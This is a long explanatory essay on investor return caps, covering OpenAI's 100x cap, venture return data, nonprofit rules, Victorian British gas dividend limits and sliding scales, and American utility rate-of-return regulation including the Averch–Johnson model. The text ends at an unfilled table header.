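# Investor return caps in practice: have limits on profit changed what companies do?

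## What a return cap is and how to tell whether it binds

A return cap is a rule that limits what investors may receive from an enterprise. Legislatures, regulators and founders have written such rules for gas and electricity suppliers, health insurers, housing companies and social enterprises, among others. The AI company OpenAI (2019) limited its first outside investors to 100 times the money they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Some rule-makers wanted lower prices for customers, some wanted the public to share in a windfall, and others hoped that a company with less to gain from profit would make different decisions. Changing decisions is the hardest of these aims to achieve and to check, because a cap can redistribute a great deal of money without changing what the company does.

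### The terms of a cap

In *Between purpose and profit*, a thesis on Dutch company law, the legal scholar Nena van der Horst (2026) describes profit distribution as a set of separate rules rather than the usual two-way choice between for-profit and nonprofit. These rules determine who may receive profit, what share they may receive, who decides on payment, and what limits apply. A legislator or founder can change any one of them without changing the others. For a return cap, six choices matter most.

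A return cap limits returns relative to a quantity called the cap base. The base may be the money that shareholders paid for their shares, the company's physical capital, the premiums it collects, or the sum that one particular investor put in. The company can enlarge most of these bases. For example, if investors may earn 10% on physical capital, the company can raise their permitted income by building more. The cap itself can be a yearly rate, a multiple of the sum invested, a share of profit or a profit margin.

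Whether a cap binds also depends on which payments it covers. Shareholders can get money out through dividends, by selling shares back to the company, or by selling them to someone else, and a cap on dividends alone doesn't limit the other two. Suppose a company may pay at most $10 a year in dividends on a share that first sold for $100. If investors accept a 5% return elsewhere and expect the $10 to continue, they will pay about $200 for the share. The first owner can then sell it for double the original price, even though the dividend never exceeds the cap.

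The residual claimant is whoever receives the profit left after the capped investors have had their share. This may be the company's customers (through lower prices), the state, a charity, or the company itself, which keeps the money in reserve. If the money stays in the company, its managers decide how to use it.

The remaining choices are who enforces the cap and who can amend it. A regulator with access to the accounts is more independent of investors than a board they helped appoint. The power to amend probably deserves more attention than it gets. If the people who would gain from a higher cap can also vote for one, investors may treat the cap as provisional from the day they buy in, and it will then influence them less than its level suggests.

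### Three effects that are easy to confuse

A cap can affect who gets the money, who is willing to invest, and what the company does. Evidence that a cap has one of these effects is not evidence that it has the others.

The effect on who gets the money is a matter of arithmetic. Once returns pass the cap, the excess goes to the residual claimant.

A return cap affects who invests before it limits any payout, because investors act on the returns they expect. Shareholders are paid last if a company fails, and van der Horst describes their claim on profit as compensation for that risk. If a cap reduces that compensation, some will invest elsewhere. Van der Horst and van Uchelen (2025), in *Social Enterprises and the Role of Profit in Company Law*, regard limits on distribution as an important way to protect a social purpose, but they leave open how a company with such limits can attract capital.

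*Between purpose and profit* distinguishes two effects on conduct. Profit that a company may not pay out remains available to spend on its purpose. The prospect of receiving profit also shapes how directors and employees behave, so a smaller prospect might change their behaviour. Van der Horst found only scattered earlier studies of these effects, most of them quantitative, and none that compared how far companies under different distribution rules pursued their stated purposes.

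A cap can redistribute profit without changing conduct because, below the cap, investors still gain from every extra dollar. If investors hope for 5 times their money under a cap of 100 times, they will want the same prices, cost cuts and product launches as investors with no cap. Suppose their stake unexpectedly turns out to be worth 150 times what they paid. The residual claimant collects a third of its value, even though the cap gave nobody a reason to decide differently while the stake was growing.

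A cap binds when investors would earn more without it, so it changes what they receive or expect to receive. A slack cap is set so high that no likely outcome would reach it.

### A worked example

If an investor pays $10 million for 10% of a company under a cap of 100 times the investment (100x), the most the investor can receive is $1 billion. TechCrunch gave the same figure for a $10 million stake when OpenAI announced its cap. A 10% stake is worth $1 billion when the company is worth $10 billion, so the cap binds only above that valuation. If the company later issues new shares to other investors and the stake shrinks to 5%, the threshold doubles to $20 billion. In general, a cap of m times an investment I binds once the company's value exceeds m × I ÷ s, where s is the investor's final stake. Dilution therefore loosens this kind of cap, because the maximum payout stays the same but the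 company must be worth more for the investor to reach it.

Multiples must be converted before they can be compared with the yearly rates that regulators use. If the investor is paid only at the end of T years, a multiple of m is a yearly return of m^(1/T) − 1.

| Multiple | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 14.9% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| 10x | 58.5% | 25.9% | 12.2% |
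| 100x | 151% | 58.5% | 25.9% |

A 100x return in ten years is about 58% a year. An investor who earns 20% a year and reinvests the gains would have about 6.2x after ten years and would need some 25 years to reach 100x. If the company instead pays out the 20% every year and the investor spends it, the total after ten years is 3x, counting the return of the original sum. A cap on the multiple allows a lower annual return the longer the investor waits, which gives investors a reason to want their money early.

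Investments seldom return 100x, even in venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) cites data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures showing that almost two thirds of financings in the previous decade lost money and fewer than 4% returned 10x or more. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (Farina, Arpaia and colleagues, 2023) fits a power law to several similar data sets. Under this fit, the chance that a deal returns at least x times the money invested is (x ÷ 0.35)^−1.05. That is about 3% for 10x, close to Levine's figure, and about 0.26% for 100x, or one deal in 380.

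A 100x cap can clearly bind in expectation even though hardly any venture investor ever reaches it, because much of their profit comes from rare deals. If no deal can return more than 1,000x, the same curve implies that a 100x cap on every deal would remove a little over a fifth of the expected proceeds. The exact fraction depends on the extreme tail, where data are scarcest.

Lower caps cost investors far more. The CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment analysts, published a stylised portfolio of 100 investments of $1 million each. The best deal pays 50x, the next four pay 18x and ten more pay 5x. Another 25 pay 1.8x, and the other 60 are a total loss. Those outcomes add up to $217 million, though the article gives the total as $260 million. A 100x cap changes nothing. A 10x cap affects only five deals but cuts the proceeds to $145 million. If the money comes back after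 ten years, the yearly return drops from 8.1% to 3.8% before fees, and an investor who can earn 5% elsewhere would refuse to invest. With a 3x cap, the portfolio loses money.

The damage is so large because the cap applies to each deal separately, while the investor still bears every failure in full. Farina and colleagues simulated funds in which no deal could return more than a fixed multiple. Their limit represented how far a company can grow in practice, but a contractual cap works the same way mathematically. With a ceiling of 50x, the chance of doubling the fund's money rose with the number of investments up to about 40 and then fell, because each success could make up for fewer failures. A cap on the fund as a whole would do much less damage. In Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*, the top-decile threshold for funds that started in 2017 is 4.08x, so a 5x cap on the whole fund would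 not have bound for at least nine in ten of them. A 5x cap on each deal would cut the stylised portfolio from $217 million to $120 million.

### A safe project and a risky one

The investor in the earlier example has $10 million in the company and a 10% stake. The company must choose between two projects. The safe one is certain to make the company worth $2 billion. The risky one has a one-in-four chance of making it worth $9 billion and otherwise leaves it worthless. The expected payments on the stake, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

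| | Investor, safe project | Investor, risky project | Residual claimant, safe project | Residual claimant, risky project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100x cap (slack) | 200 | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| 30x cap (binding) | 200 | 75 | 0 | 150 |

Under the 100x cap the investor prefers the risky project, just as an uncapped investor would. Under the 30x cap the stake can never pay more than $300 million, so the risky project is worth only $75 million to the investor, who prefers the safe one. An investor with a binding cap begins to think like a lender, who loses if things go badly and gains nothing extra if they go very well. If failure would only bankrupt the company, the cap has steered it away from the more valuable project. But if failure would also injure people outside the company, this may be what whoever set the cap wanted.

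In the right-hand columns of the table, however, the residual claimant receives nothing from the safe project and $150 million, on average, from the risky one. A charity that both controls the company and collects the excess therefore has a financial reason, which its capped investors lack, to choose the risky project. It may well care more about other things than money. Still, the effect of a binding cap on risk depends on who makes the decision and how the managers are paid.

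### The nonprofit as a cap of zero

The strictest cap is the nondistribution constraint, an old rule that bars a nonprofit from distributing its net earnings to the people who control it. For those people, the cap is zero. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann treats this rule as the defining feature of a nonprofit in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (1981). A nonprofit may still make a profit, and it may pay reasonable salaries and a reasonable price for capital, such as interest on a loan. According to Hansmann, the rule exists because donors and customers often cannot see what their money buys. A parent who pays for day care, for example, cannot watch the staff all day, so it helps to know that the centre has no owner who profits from skimping.

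This cap is meant to change conduct, and there is some sign that it does. An essay published by the Society for Institutional & Organizational Economics (SIOE) cites a comparison by the economists Ballou and Weisbrod, which found that nonprofit hospitals relied more on salary and less on bonuses to pay their chief executives than for-profit hospitals did. But weaker incentives can also lead to waste. *Agents Without Principals*, a law review article on nonprofits, points out that without shareholders demanding profit, an organisation can become inefficient, and that the waste might cost more than the profit it would otherwise have paid out. The general name for the higher spending that a cap encourages is cost inflation.

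Hansmann also considered a nonprofit that sold outsiders a claim on its earnings with no ceiling or, "what is the same thing", with a ceiling too high for its expected earnings to reach. He thought no rational investor would buy such a claim, because the managers would gain nothing from producing a surplus for investors. They would instead cut prices, raise costs and quality, and pursue size and prestige. If such a security did appear, he would suspect that its holders had some influence over the management. Small shareholders in large ordinary companies also have little control and still buy shares, which Hansmann explains by noting that managers of those companies have to fear a takeover if returns fall too low.

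Control matters just as much when the law permits a capped return. New York and Pennsylvania allowed nonprofits to sell "subventions", which pay up to a stated rate if the organisation can afford it, and let the nonprofit's members hold them. New York tied the maximum rate to its legal limit on interest, while Pennsylvania set no maximum. Hansmann warned that members in Pennsylvania could turn subventions into something close to ordinary voting shares.

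### Four tests

The simplest test of whether a cap binds is whether returns reached it. If they did, and the excess went to the residual claimant, the cap changed who got the money, but it may not have changed how anyone behaved.

A pile-up of returns just below the cap is more informative. Economists call this bunching, and Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, reviews its use in studies of taxation and other fields. The review distinguishes kinks, where the reward for each further dollar changes, from notches, where crossing a line abruptly changes the total reward. A simple cap creates a kink because the investor gains nothing from profit above it. A rule that also imposes a fine for crossing the line creates a notch. To look for bunching, a researcher plots how many companies earn each rate of return, fits a smooth curve to the rates well away from the cap, and counts how many more companies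 fall just below the cap than the curve predicts. An excess means that companies are responding, but it doesn't show whether they lowered prices, let costs rise or moved income into another year's accounts. The method also needs data from many companies or many years, so it is little use for a single firm with a single cap.

Changes in a cap give the best evidence of whether it affects what companies do. If a legislature lowers a cap from 10% to 7% and companies then change their prices, investment or spending, while similar companies under an unchanged rule do not, the lower cap is a likely cause. But caps rarely change at random. Investors press for a higher cap when the old one starts to limit their returns or when the company needs more capital, and either can change the company's behaviour by itself.

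Finally, profit may have reappeared elsewhere. Hansmann describes a doctor and his wife in New York who owned a real estate company and set up a nonprofit nursing home. They sat on the home's board and were paid to manage it, and the home rented its building from their company. The rent per bed was 60% above the maximum that the state health department and the nursing home association had agreed for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The department also found that the home had budgeted far too little for food and nursing. The couple had taken their profit as rent, and the patients got the poor care that nonprofit status was supposed to prevent. The accounts of a capped organisation alone will seldom reveal this kind of profit shifting. Detecting it requires looking at the organisation's landlords, suppliers and lenders, and at who owns them.

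A cap that no investor ever reaches is the hardest to interpret, because low returns are consistent with three explanations. The cap may have been slack. It may have deterred the investors who hoped for the highest returns, so that the company stayed small or took on only projects with modest prospects. Or the managers may have spent the surplus before it could reach anyone, as Hansmann expected of managers who gain nothing by producing one. Comparing the company with uncapped rivals can separate these explanations. The useful comparisons are whether it raised the money it sought, what price investors paid for its shares, what kind of investors they were, and how its costs moved. If it raised all it wanted on its rivals' terms and kept its costs in line with theirs, the cap was probably slack. If it had to sell its shares at a discount, or raised money only from philanthropists, the cap may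 have been binding even before the company made a profit.

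## Dividend limits on British gas companies in the nineteenth century

Some British gas companies reached their dividend cap, and the House of Commons argued for years over what they did after that. From 1847, the cap was usually 10% a year. Parliament wrote it into the Acts that let the companies operate, and most of the companies had no competitor in their district.

Public gas supply began in Britain in 1812. Companies made gas from coal and piped it to street lamps and buildings, and they needed an Act of Parliament to dig up the streets. *Technical Efficiency under Alternative Regulatory Regimes* (Hammond, Johnes and Robinson, 2000) reports that the earliest Acts did not limit profits because Parliament expected competition to protect customers. Rivals competed for a time, and some streets had three gas mains. But duplicate pipes wasted money, and Parliament soon concluded that competition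 would not last. It began to limit dividends as early as 1818. The Metropolis Gas Act 1860 then gave the London companies effective monopolies in their own areas, and Parliament later extended the arrangement to the rest of the country.

Parliament set the dividend limit at a generous 10% because it also wanted people to invest. Sir Charles Adderley, the minister responsible for trade, said in 1877 that the early companies had been so poor that Parliament practically fixed "an artificial profit" for them.

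### How the 10% limit worked

The *Gasworks Clauses Act 1847*, in the Irish Statute Book's text, set out standard terms that Parliament could include in a gas company's own Act. Under these terms, a company's yearly dividends could not exceed 10% of its paid-up capital (the money shareholders had paid for their shares) unless its own Act set a different rate.

One large exception allowed a company to pay more than 10% to make up for earlier years in which it had paid less. If it paid 6% for five years, it fell 20 percentage points behind and could then pay 12% for ten years. The limit therefore applied to the long-run average, which was better for investors in a risky new business than a strict yearly maximum.

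Any profit beyond the permitted dividend went into a reserve fund, which the company invested and built up until it equalled a tenth of its nominal capital, the face value of its shares. The company could draw on the fund to bring a poor year's dividend up to 10% or, if two magistrates certified the need, to meet an extraordinary claim. If shareholders had paid for their shares in full, a full reserve could cover one year's dividend at the maximum rate.

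Customers had to petition for a lower price. Any two of them could apply to the county magistrates (in Scotland, the sheriff), who could appoint an accountant to examine the company's books at the company's expense. The company had to lower its price only if profits had passed the limit, the arrears were paid and the reserve was full. The new price still had to leave it a profit as close as possible to 10%. Petitioners found to have no case risked paying the costs.

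This was a weak form of enforcement. No official routinely checked the accounts, although each company had to file a yearly summary that anyone could inspect for a shilling. A petition could succeed only if there was excess profit, and a company would have none if it let its costs rise or increased the capital on which it paid dividends.

### New shares at par

In April 1877 the Commons debated the most lucrative way round the limit. In a speech recorded in Hansard, Mr Raikes, the Chairman of Ways and Means, whose department handled private bills, made the case against the companies. He said that a company already paying 10% would create new shares and offer them to its existing shareholders at face value. The shares were worth much more on the market, so the shareholders made an immediate gain. The new shares also carried dividends, which used up profit that should have gone into cheaper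 gas.

Suppose a company's £100 shares pay 10% and sell for £200, like the capped share in the earlier example. The company needs £10,000 for new works.

| | Offered to existing holders at par | Sold at auction |
|---|---|---|
| Shares issued | 100 | 50 |
| Price of each share | £100 | £200 |
| Money raised | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Extra dividends each year | £1,000 | £500 |
| Immediate gain to existing holders | £10,000 | None |

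The cap limited dividends to a percentage of paid-up capital, which a company could increase whether or not it needed the money. In a second debate, reported in Hansard for 20 April, W. E. Forster, who had chaired a committee on the London gas companies, argued that a company able to earn 10% must aim "to be as extravagant as possible" so that it could pay 10% on future capital too. Forster was well informed, but this was an argument about incentives, and he offered no measurement of how much money companies had wasted.

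Raikes described one case without naming the company. It supplied a fairly large town and had started with £16,000 of capital, then obtained an increase to £24,000. It now wanted permission to raise another £48,000 of "improvement capital" at 7%. The existing shares could receive a maximum of 10%, or £2,400 a year, and the new ones would add £3,360. The town's local board had offered £110,000 for the business, which the company rejected as too low. To an investor content with 5%, £2,400 a year is worth only £48,000, so the capped dividend alone can't explain the offer. The difference probably reflected both profit above the limit, which a public owner could have collected, and the prospect of more cheap shares. Raikes held that the whole £86,000 between the capital and the offer rightly belonged to consumers.

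The *Imperial Gas Act 1869*, published by vLex, records that the Imperial Gas Company in London had spent more than £280,000 of its profits on capital works. An Act of 1854 let the company issue bonds for that sum and distribute them among its shareholders. Since Parliament had approved the arrangement, it was hardly a breach of the rules, but it gave shareholders a return on money they had never put in.

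Raikes's claim about the Leicester Gas Company was less well supported. He said the company had tried to raise capital for its shareholders' benefit and had dropped the bill once his own proposal appeared. A Mr Heygate, who had received protests from the company, replied that the claim was "entirely unfounded" and that even the bill's opponents had not made it.

The companies' defenders had a reasonable case for offering new shares to existing shareholders first. Parliament's model clauses of 1863 said that companies should do this when existing shares stood at a premium, and buyers had paid more for their shares because they expected such offers. If Parliament now stopped the practice, those buyers would bear the loss, while earlier holders who had sold would keep their gains. A Mr Rodwell, who led the opposition to Raikes, added that extending the mains to outlying districts often earned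 less than 10% and so lowered the dividend for all shareholders. Cheap new shares gave existing holders some compensation for agreeing to these extensions.

### The auction rule

Raikes wanted companies to sell new shares by public auction or tender at the best price they could get. The premium over face value then goes to the company instead of to existing shareholders, so they gain nothing when it raises unnecessary capital. The company can also raise the same sum with fewer shares. An earlier remedy had been to allow only 6% or 7% on additional capital, but this reduced the shareholders' gain without eliminating it. If investors accept a 5% return, a £100 share paying 7% is still worth £140.

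Several towns, including Nottingham, Brighton, Bristol and Newcastle, already had such clauses in their gas Acts, and Parliament had put them into the Acts of two big London companies in 1876. The argument in 1877 was over whether to make them the general rule. Companies had to return to Parliament whenever they wanted to raise more capital, and the Commons could then change their terms. But it relied on small committees that each considered one bill and could easily miss something. Mr Goldney recalled a committee that sat from May to August 1867 and drew up principles for regulating London's gas. Two years later, another committee passed a bill for the Imperial company that included none of those principles, and its members said they had never heard of them. The House had to send the bill back.

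The Commons rejected a weaker alternative by 256 votes to 84. It then adopted a standing order, a permanent rule of procedure, that required an auction clause in every bill letting an existing gas company raise capital. A committee could make an exception if it gave reasons. According to Hansard, the House of Lords adopted a similar order that July.

Raikes maintained that auctions were good for the companies too. He said that shares in the Gas Light and Coke Company, the largest in England, had risen by 10% or 12% almost as soon as its 1876 Act imposed auctions. The rise is poor evidence, because the same Act gave the company a chance to pay dividends of more than 10%.

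### The sliding scale

An auction removed the reward for raising unnecessary capital, but it gave a company no reason to save coal or labour. If shareholders were already receiving 10% and the reserve was full, they gained nothing from lower costs. The sliding scale was meant to give them a share of the savings. Parliament set a standard price for gas and a standard dividend. A company could pay more than the standard dividend if it charged less than the standard price, and had to pay less if it charged more.

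The idea first appeared in an Act for Great Grimsby in 1867, according to Hammond and colleagues. London's Metropolitan Board of Works proposed it for the capital's companies in 1875. Most of the larger ones refused at first, though the Gas Light and Coke Company soon agreed. Its 1876 bargain set a standard dividend of 10% at a standard price of 3s. 9d. per thousand cubic feet, according to Hansard's report on the *Gas Light and Coke Company Bill*. That price was 45 pence (d.), at 12 pence to the shilling (s.).

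If each penny off the price raised the maximum dividend by a quarter of a percentage point, a cut of nine pence, to 3s., would raise the maximum from 10% to 12.25%. A price rise of nine pence would lower it to 7.75%. The adjustment per penny varied between companies. One company's Act of 1900 set it at 2s. 8d. per £100 of stock, or about 0.13 of a percentage point.

The strength of this incentive depended on how much gas the company sold for each pound of capital. If it sold 200,000 cubic feet a year for every £100, a ninepenny price cut would cost it £7.50 in revenue, and the higher dividend would cost another £2.25. To afford both, it would have to reduce its costs by £9.75, of which shareholders would keep 23% and customers the rest. Under the fixed limit, shareholders already receiving 10% would have kept none of the saving.

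Since the dividend now depended on price, a company might also have been tempted to sell worse gas. Parliament set minimum brightness standards to prevent this. A Victorian magazine article in Dickens Journals Online gives the minimum as ten candles in Plymouth and twelve in London.

The size of a company's capital still affected how much its shareholders could earn. In 1895 the South Metropolitan company asked to convert £2 million of capital into £4 million and to halve its statutory dividend from 10% to 5%. An opponent quoted in Hansard called this "watering" the capital. The conversion alone would have left the permitted dividend at £200,000 a year. But if the percentage added to the dividend for each penny cut from the gas price had stayed the same, doubling the capital would have doubled what shareholders gained from each price cut.

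A more serious weakness was that the scale ignored general price changes. Companies adopted it while prices were falling, and Hammond and colleagues think it almost certain that some dividends rose with no gain in efficiency. During the First World War, costs rose so fast that the standard prices no longer covered them, and Parliament suspended the system for two years in 1918. From 1920 the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, could revise a standard price on application. This helped with inflation but also let companies ask for higher standard prices. According to Hansard, the Gas Light and Coke Company applied in 1925 to raise its standard price from 11d. per therm, a unit of heat. It had paid a dividend of 5.33% the year before, and an MP objected that its production costs had not risen since 1923.

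### Did the rules change how companies performed?

The 10% limit doesn't seem to have stopped the industry from raising money. The industry grew steadily through the century, and Rodwell believed that investors had put about £100 million into gas shares by 1877. Investors' representatives said that threats of harsher treatment did affect them. In 1867, according to Hansard, an opponent of a new gas bill told the Commons that it had already reduced the value of gas property by £2 million and left some companies unable to raise capital. He was trying to stop the bill, which is a reason to be cautious about the figure.

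There is better evidence on efficiency, but it comes from 1937, when private gas companies operated under three different systems. Under the maximum price system, Parliament capped both the price and the dividend. The second system was the sliding scale. The third, the basic price system, began with the South Metropolitan company in 1920. It set a basic price of 11d. per therm and a basic dividend of 5%, which the company did not have to cut if it raised its price. If its average price was below the basic price, it could divide up to a third of its customers' savings equally between shareholders and employees. For example, if it sold 80 million therms at 8d., customers saved £1 million, and shareholders and employees could share up to £333,333.

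Hammond and colleagues compared 117 companies for which they could find labour costs. They used data envelopment analysis, which compares each company with the best performers in the sample, or with a mixture of them, to calculate how far it could have reduced its inputs while making the same amount of gas. The inputs were coal, labour, coke, oil and the length of the mains, which stood in for capital. A score of 0.80 means that the company could have made the same amount of gas with 80% of its inputs.

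| | Maximum price | Sliding scale | Basic price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 24 | 70 | 23 |
| Average gas made (million cubic feet) | 445 | 694 | 4,332 |
| Average technical efficiency | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Fully efficient companies | 9 | 19 | 13 |

The basic price companies score well above the others, and the study concludes that incentive regulation worked. The results for the sliding scale are much weaker. Its companies average less than four points above those under the maximum price system, and scores vary so much within each group that the standard error of this difference is about five points. Under the sliding scale, 27% of companies were fully efficient, compared with 37% under the maximum price system.

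The lead of the basic price companies is too large to be explained by chance, but the system may not have caused it. These companies made nearly ten times as much gas on average as those under a maximum price. The method allows for scale, but a very large company has few others of its size to be compared with, which tends to inflate its score. Companies had also chosen to adopt the system, and well-run ones may have been the most eager to do so. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of regime could have biased the comparison and that they could not test this with their data. The study also cannot separate the effects of payments to shareholders from those of bonuses to staff. By 1937, gas also faced strong competition from electricity, which gave every company a reason to watch its costs whatever its dividend rule.

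### The railway power of 1844

Parliament tried a different kind of limit on the railways. Critics had already warned that capping dividends would fail. *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain* (Bailey, 2003) quotes the MP James Morrison, who said in 1836 that the public could never trace "the thousand channels in which profits may be distributed under other names". In 1843 the economist J. R. McCulloch added that a dividend limit tempts a prosperous company into side projects of doubtful value, a problem economists later studied in electricity regulation. William Gladstone finished reading McCulloch's book a week before he became President of the Board of Trade, and he introduced a railway bill in 1844.

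Under the *Railway Regulation Act 1844*, a railway company could pay any dividend it liked. But once a new line was 21 years old, the Treasury could lower its fares and charges if profits had averaged 10% or more of paid-up capital over three years. The lower charges had to be calculated to bring profits down to 10%, and the government had to guarantee the company that 10% for as long as they applied. The arrangement was then fixed for another 21 years unless the company agreed to change it. The public would have paid for any shortfall, and a company with a guaranteed profit would have had little reason to control its costs.

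The Treasury appears never to have used the power. It could not give notice to a company until Parliament had passed a further Act to authorise the guarantee. The earliest lines covered by the 1844 Act became eligible in January 1866, but Bailey notes that by 1865 railways were yielding only about 4% a year, so the average line was far below the threshold. The lines most likely to reach it were the leading ones that had been paying 6% to 10% when Gladstone introduced his bill, but the Act exempted every railway that Parliament had authorised before that session. The prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, had argued that their shareholders had invested "on the faith of Parliament". Rodwell made a similar argument for the owners of gas shares 33 years later.

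## Allowed returns for American electricity and gas utilities

American states regulate utility prices directly, whereas Parliament capped gas companies' dividends and left customers to petition for lower prices. A state commission decides what return a utility's shareholders should earn, then approves prices that should produce it. This system, known as rate-of-return regulation, covers the investor-owned companies that serve about three quarters of American electricity and gas customers.

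### How a rate case works

A commission sets prices in a proceeding called a rate case, which lasts about ten months. The company submits its planned spending, and the commission decides how much of it is prudent (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, 2025). The commission usually takes operating costs from a single twelve-month period, the test year, and uses them until the next case. Fuel is the main exception, because a formula automatically passes changes in its cost on to customers.

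The commission then works out the rate base, which is the value of the power lines, pipes, buildings and other capital the company owns. Lenders and shareholders each supply about half the money for it. Lenders receive interest, and the commission sets a rate for shareholders, called the allowed return on equity. Suppose a company has a rate base of $10 billion, pays 5% on its debt and has an allowed return on equity of 10%.

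| Item | Calculation | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs, depreciation and taxes | From the test year | 1,250 |
| Interest | 5% of $5 billion | 250 |
| Return to shareholders | 10% of $5 billion | 500 |
| Revenue needed | | 2,000 |

If the company sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year, its average price has to be 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Interest on debt causes little argument because the company can show what it pays. The return on equity is harder to settle because nobody can observe the lowest return that shareholders would accept. Between 1980 and 2022, electricity companies requested an average return on equity of 13.16%, and commissions allowed an average of 12.28%. The average requested and allowed returns on debt were almost the same.

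Two Supreme Court decisions, summarised in Rode and Fischbeck's *Regulated equity returns* (2019), provide the legal standard. Under *Bluefield* (1923), the return should keep an efficiently run utility creditworthy and able to raise money. Under *Hope* (1944), it should be "commensurate with returns on investments in other enterprises having corresponding risks". *Hope* also left commissions free to choose their method, provided the result was reasonable. Many look at the returns other commissions have allowed. Synapse Energy Economics' *Utility Returns on Equity* objects that by "other enterprises" the Court meant any business of similar risk, including unregulated businesses, which have no allowed return. If commissions mostly copy each other, a return that is too high in one state can spread to the others and persist.

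The allowed return is a target that the company can beat or miss. Prices other than the fuel charge generally stay fixed until the next case, on average a little over three years later. If the company in the example saves $50 million a year in the meantime, its shareholders earn 11% instead of 10%, ignoring tax, and if a mild summer costs it $50 million, they earn 9%. A Victorian gas company that was already paying its full 10% had no such reason to save money. But the American company keeps the saving only until the next case, when the commission will lower its prices.

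Utilities usually earn close to their allowed return. Rode and Fischbeck found that the 15 companies in the Dow Jones Utility Average, a share index, earned on average 96% of the allowed return between 1980 and 2018. The comparison is rough because the earnings are those of parent companies, which may also own other businesses. Still, a monopoly supplier of electricity could almost certainly charge more than these companies do, so the cap does limit their profits. It can still allow shareholders a higher return than would be needed to get them to invest.

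### Earnings sharing

Some commissions add an earnings-sharing rule, which makes a utility give customers part of any profit above its allowed return. Suppose the company in the example may keep the first quarter of a percentage point above 10%, must split the next half point equally with customers, and must give them everything beyond that. If it earns 11.2%, shareholders keep 0.5 of the extra 1.2 points, or $25 million, and customers receive the other 0.7 points, or $35 million.

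Under this rule shareholders cannot receive a return above 10.5%. Customers benefit without waiting for the next rate case, but the company has less reason to cut costs. Once its earnings pass 10.75%, it gains nothing from further savings and may as well do next year's maintenance early. The sliding scale for British gas companies involved the same choice about how much of each saving to leave with shareholders.

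Earnings sharing can involve noticeable sums. We Energies, a Wisconsin utility, listed more than $225 million of savings from earnings sharing and federal tax credits in its 2026 rate request, though the amount from sharing alone can't be determined from this total.

Iowa has a different check, a second proceeding that state law requires about a year after a company's prices take effect if they are based on forecast costs. The Iowa Utilities Commission's *Subsequent Proceeding Final Decision and Order* (2026) describes one for Interstate Power and Light. The company and the commission proposed different twelve-month periods for the check, and the commission then chose a third.

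### The Averch–Johnson effect

W. E. Forster told the Commons in 1877 that a gas company able to earn 10% on new capital would aim to be extravagant. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued mathematically that a company will use too much capital for the amount it produces if its allowed return is higher than its cost of capital. A related concern applies to health insurers, whose permitted margin can grow with their spending on care.

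The model uses these symbols:

- R is the company's revenue.
- L is the amount of labour, which stands for every input that earns no return, and w is the wage.
- K is the amount of capital.
- r is the yearly cost of a dollar of capital, meaning the return that investors require.
- s is the return that the commission allows on each dollar of capital. The model assumes that s is greater than r.

The company chooses K and L to maximise its profit, R − wL − rK. The commission's limit is R − wL ≤ sK, so the money left after paying for labour can't exceed s for each dollar of capital. To solve the problem, economists add a multiplier, λ, which measures how much profit would rise if the commission relaxed the limit by one dollar. It lies between 0 and 1 when the limit binds. The company then maximises

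R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK).

At the maximum, a small change in labour or capital makes no difference to this expression. If R′(L) and R′(K) are the extra revenue from one more unit of each, the two conditions are

(1 − λ)(R′(L) − w) = 0, so R′(L) = w

(1 − λ)R′(K) = r − λs, so R′(K) = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ).

Under the first condition, the regulated company hires until the last worker brings in exactly the wage, as any company would. Under the second, it keeps buying capital after the last dollar brings in only r, the point where an ordinary company would stop, because it treats capital as costing λ(s − r)/(1 − λ) less than it does. When the limit binds, its profit is exactly (s − r)K, so every additional dollar of capital raises the profit it may keep.

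If investors require a 7% return, the commission allows 10% and λ is 0.4, the company treats capital as costing 5%. Suppose it can replace a repair crew costing $600,000 a year with $10 million of equipment that never wears out. At 7%, the equipment costs $700,000 a year, so an unregulated company would keep the crew. The regulated company calculates the cost at 5%, or $500,000 a year, and buys the equipment.

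In the model, lowering the allowed return does not fix this. Suppose a monopoly with $K billion of capital earns a return of (15 − K/2)% on that capital after paying for labour, and investors require 7%.

| Allowed return | Capital chosen | Return on the last dollar | Profit above the cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $8 billion | 7% | $320 million |
| 10% | $10 billion | 5% | $300 million |
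| 8% | $14 billion | 1% | $140 million |

As the allowed return falls towards 7%, the company earns less on each dollar of capital and makes up for part of the loss by investing more. Some of the extra capital is useful because it serves customers whom an unregulated monopoly would have priced out. But the company could serve the same customers at lower cost with less capital and more labour.

Real commissions leave prices in place for years and can refuse imprudent spending, whereas the commission in the model enforces its limit continuously and accepts any investment the company makes. Primeaux and Nelson, in *The Rate of Return, Rate Base Methods, and the Regulatory Constraint*, also object that the model ignores how commissions value capital. The allowed rate of return and the valuation method depend on each other, so the allowed rate alone doesn't determine how tight the limit is.

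### How far allowed returns exceed the cost of equity

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis tested whether the allowed return is too high and whether companies respond by owning more capital. They used about 3,600 electricity and gas rate cases that commissions decided between 1980 and 2022. The database includes every case in which a company asked for a change of at least $5 million or a commission approved one of at least $3 million.

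Their main benchmark for the cost of equity is the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), which many commissions also use:

required return = risk-free rate + β × market risk premium.

The risk-free rate is the yield on government bonds. The market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares, and β measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market. If government bonds yield 4%, β is 0.7 and the premium is 5%, shareholders require a return of 7.5%. With a β of 0.9 and a premium of 7%, they require 10.3%. Experts can defend a wide range of values, so a utility and a consumer group can use the same formula and reach very different answers.

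Dunkle Werner and Jarvis therefore calculated a central, a high and a low estimate of the required return. They also used several other benchmarks, including the return allowed by the British regulator and two that start from allowed returns in January 1995 and adjust them for later changes in bond yields. The table shows how many percentage points American allowed returns were above each benchmark.

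| Benchmark | 2006 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
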